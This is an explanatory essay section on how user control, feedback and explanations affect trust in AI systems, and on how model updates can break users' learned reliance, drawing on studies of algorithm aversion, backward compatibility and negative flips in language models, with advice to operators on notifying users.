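The strongest evidence that control can increase reliance comes from a task with right answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

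In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could instead overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

In a second study of 816 people, the amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. People in the 2-percentile group who chose the model changed its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

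A third study tested whether the effect lasted once people had seen their results. The 818 participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied at first and later thought better of the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. However, the people who had been unable to adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no mistakes of their own to compare with the model's.

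In this case, relying more on the model made people more accurate. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted them by up to 10 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts freely were wrong by 20.3, worse than the other model users. Control therefore helped mainly by getting more people to use the model, rather than by improving its forecasts.

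The option to adjust a model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, even though such a small adjustment can barely change a forecast. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same option might have increased over-reliance. An operator who adds a control should therefore check whether people still reject wrong recommendations, as well as whether they use the system more.

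### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied feedback and explanations together in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails and reviewed a model's predictions of whether each of 20 emails was about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. One group could not give feedback, another corrected or confirmed the model's labels, and a third suggested three words that the model should use. The researchers told both feedback groups that the model would learn from their feedback after the session.

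In the first experiment, with 178 people, the model was right on 15 of the 20 emails. Being able to give feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, while explanations did the opposite. Results were worst when people saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. Participants' comments suggested that their frustration came mainly from the model's poor quality, which the explanations exposed. The researchers had expected it to come from being unable to fix the errors they saw.

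People who suggested words trusted the model more than those who gave no feedback, yet they thought it was less accurate. These results are compatible because the accuracy question was whether the model could distinguish the two sports, while the trust question was whether people would trust it to sort their boss's emails. Someone who expects a poor model to learn might reasonably say yes to the second question. By contrast, the trust questions in the face experiments were mostly about how well the system was already performing. Some of the apparent conflict between these studies may therefore come from their different measures of trust.

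The second experiment, with 180 people, used a better model that was right on 18 of the 20 emails. Feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. But people trusted the model less when the researchers asked them to suggest words without showing them an explanation than when they got neither a request nor an explanation. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to suggest words without knowing which ones the model already uses.

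Participants often expected the model to improve even when they had no reason to. In the first experiment, 47% of those who gave no feedback thought the model would do better on new emails. Some believed it would learn from its own mistakes, and others thought such programs naturally get better with use.

When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. The better model's accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.1% and 95.8%, respectively. Participants had expected about as much improvement from both models, with average ratings of 5.2 and 5.0 out of 7. A user who gives careful feedback to an already good system may therefore be disappointed even if the operator uses all of it.

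### Does subjectivity explain the conflict?

| Task | What people could do | Was there a right answer? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photographs, 2020 | Redraw wrong boxes | Yes, and it was obvious | Lower trust and lower estimated accuracy |
| Faces in photographs, 2026 | Redraw wrong boxes | Yes, and it was obvious | A greater impression of decline, but no significant change in trust |
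| Textbook passages | Correct the subject or choose words | Yes for the subject, but not for the words | No significant effect |
| Test forecasts | Adjust the model's forecasts | Yes, but people did not know it at the time | Much greater use of the model |
| Emails, weaker model | Correct labels or suggest words | Yes, and it was usually obvious | Higher trust, but lower perceived accuracy among those who suggested words |
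| Emails, better model | Correct labels or suggest words | Yes, and it was usually obvious | Lower trust when people had to suggest words without an explanation |

Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. Deciding whether an email is about hockey is no more subjective than identifying a face in a photograph, yet being able to correct the weaker email model raised trust. The test forecasts also had right answers.

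The experiments also differed in when people had to give feedback, and this difference fits the results better. In the face experiments, people only had to redraw mistakes. In the email and text experiments, people who supplied words also did so for correct predictions, and the forecasters could adjust any forecast. Feedback may do more harm when people spend most of their effort on errors. But this explanation doesn't account for why suggesting words lowered the perceived accuracy of the weaker email model, and nobody has tested it directly.

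It also matters whether people benefit from their own corrections. A forecaster who adjusts a number gets a result they prefer right away, while someone who redraws a box around a face can only hope for better boxes later. In a music app, removing an unwanted artist is more like adjusting a forecast because it changes the user's playlist, whereas labelling songs to help train a shared model is more like redrawing boxes.

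The evidence is more favourable to user control when recommendations depend on taste. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study of a system that recommended academic papers, in which people who could adjust its settings considered the same recommendations more relevant. But if the recommendations were the same, this doesn't show that the system had found better papers.

Correcting a system draws people's attention to its errors. An operator who needs corrections can reduce this effect by asking people to review a representative sample that includes correct results. Asking only for problem reports produces a list of failures with no successes for comparison. After the session, the operator can also show the overall count, such as "72 of 90 needed no correction", which corrects a mistaken impression of the system without hiding its errors.

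### When a better model misleads its users

Even if a correction improves the system, the resulting update can make users' knowledge of it out of date. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to users, calling an update compatible if the new model is still right wherever the user correctly trusted the old one.

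Operators can rarely find out what each user has learned, so the researchers also define a score that needs only the two models. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

Suppose the old model is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one on 94. If the new model is right on only 85 of the original 90, compatibility is 85/90, or 94.4%. The new model fixes nine of the old model's ten errors but makes five new ones.

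Suppose a doctor has learned exactly when to trust the old model. She accepts its advice in the 90 cases where it is right and correctly decides the other ten herself, so all 100 decisions are right. The update raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 94%, but if she does the same as before, she accepts five wrong recommendations and her own accuracy falls to 95%. She also keeps working through the ten difficult cases herself, although the model now gets nine of them right.

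She would have lost nothing if the five new errors had been among cases she already checked herself. The damage therefore depends on both how many errors are new and which cases people trust the system to handle. A beginner who hasn't learned when the old model fails has less to lose from the change and may benefit from the higher accuracy immediately.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game where an AI advised online workers on whether objects were defective. For each object, workers could accept the AI's advice or get a perfect answer but earn nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

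After 75 of the 150 objects, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. With the compatible update, the AI made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares. With the incompatible update, it made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly. People earned more after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they earned less than people whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

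The workers found out after every decision whether the AI had been right. A doctor may wait weeks for an outcome, and a programmer may never discover an error they accepted. Relearning could therefore take much longer in practice.

### Making updates more compatible

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility, which means that the new model still gets right the cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new models ranked cases better in all six comparisons, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old models had got right. The lowest figure was for predicting deaths in hospital with logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

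These were large changes from models trained on very little data, so a routine weekly update would probably be more compatible. Still, an operator who compared only average performance would have missed the problem.

As a remedy, the researchers add a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. Training adjusts a model to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The penalty multiplies the loss on each case the old model got right by 1 + λ, where λ is a number the operator chooses. If λ is 1, a new error counts twice as much as an equally confident error that the old model also made.

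A moderate penalty made the new models more compatible with little loss of performance, but very high compatibility reduced performance more. Training the new model to imitate the old one is a worse approach, because it also rewards copying the old one's mistakes.

The right penalty depends on the users. If they are mainly specialists who have spent years learning the service's weaknesses, there is more reason to give up a little accuracy for compatibility. If most users are new, or if the old model's errors are dangerous, accuracy should usually take priority.

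### Regressions in language models

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the doctor example, the negative flip rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, which equals 100% minus the compatibility score.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates reaching more than 60% across several model updates and tasks, including updates within the same model family. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. A small average improvement can therefore hide many individual gains and losses that nearly cancel out. The counts for summarisation were particularly high because summaries are scored on a continuous scale, so even a small drop can count as a flip.

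The paper's remedy is an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained to keep the new model closer to the old one where this is useful. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips by about 41% and mostly preserved the improvement in performance.

Training on people's preferences can also cause these regressions, according to *FlipGuard* (2024). They occur within the same task, unlike when a model forgets an old task while learning a new one. A model updated from user feedback can therefore start giving wrong answers to the kinds of question it used to answer correctly, even when the feedback was meant to improve those answers.

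It would help if operators could warn users which answers an update had made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available while a model answers could predict negative flips, where an answer that was right before the update becomes wrong. No signal worked in every setting, so operators can't rely on one general warning score and have to compare the versions on cases where they know the right answer.

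About 500 cases that the old model got right are enough to estimate a negative flip rate of 5.6% to within two percentage points. The operator should draw them from the tasks people use the system for, and separately examine the areas where people check the system least. The operator should also keep a set of errors that users reported and it has fixed. If one of these errors comes back, the person who reported it may conclude that giving feedback was pointless.

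Changes to a chatbot are harder to recognise because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The 2026 study made answers reproducible to identify negative flips reliably. But a user who gets a worse answer on Tuesday than on Monday usually can't tell whether the company has changed the model or the difference is due to chance.

### What to tell users

People should know what happened to their feedback. A thumbs-down might immediately change the user's recommendations, enter a log for later training, or go to someone who investigates complaints. "Thanks, this helps us improve" could describe any of these, whereas users know what to expect when they read "We won't show you this artist again" or "We may use this rating to train a future model."

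The operator should later tell users that it used their feedback only if it can verify that it did. It usually can't trace a change in a shared model to one person's rating, but it can report that it fixed a problem after 300 people complained about it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research showing that people participated more in online groups when they could see the value of their contributions. They also cite work suggesting that giving feedback that seems to have no effect can frustrate people more than having no way to give it.

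There is little evidence that such messages raise trust by themselves, since the promise of updates had no detectable effect in the face experiment. The stronger reason to send them is to correct false expectations. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining how a system treats feedback and how accurate it could become. If a system doesn't learn from use, its operator should say so, because about half of users may otherwise assume it does.

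These messages also have to be true, and users can't easily check whether they are. Participants in the face experiments tended to believe in an update that never happened, and those in the text experiments saw an improvement that didn't exist. An auditor should ask for records linking feedback to a change, not for survey results showing that users feel heard.

After an update, users need to know how it affects their work. "Improved accuracy" is poor advice for the doctor in the example, because it encourages her to trust the model more in the five cases where it has become worse. A more useful notice would be: "Accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the new version makes more mistakes with patients over 80. Check these predictions yourself."

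Such a notice is only possible if the new errors have something in common that users can recognise. If the new errors are scattered, the operator could report the negative flip rate and advise more checking for a while, but users still won't know where to look. It would then be better to make the update more compatible before releasing it. For high-stakes work, the operator could also keep the old version available and show users where the two versions disagree.

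Frequent updates make it harder to decide when to notify people. A company that releases a new model every five hours can't announce each one, but OpenAI's unannounced GPT-4o update shows the risk of assuming a change is too subtle to mention. Small changes also add up. If each of 30 updates breaks 0.2% of the answers that were still right, and none is later fixed, nearly 6% of the originally right answers will be wrong by the end.

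The operator should compare the current model with both the previous release and the version each person last used regularly. Someone who returns after a month needs one short list of the changes that affect their work instead of 30 sets of release notes.

None of these experiments tested whether telling people what got worse helps them. An operator can test this by telling a random half of a group of experienced volunteers what got worse, then comparing how often each half over-relies and under-relies on the new model.
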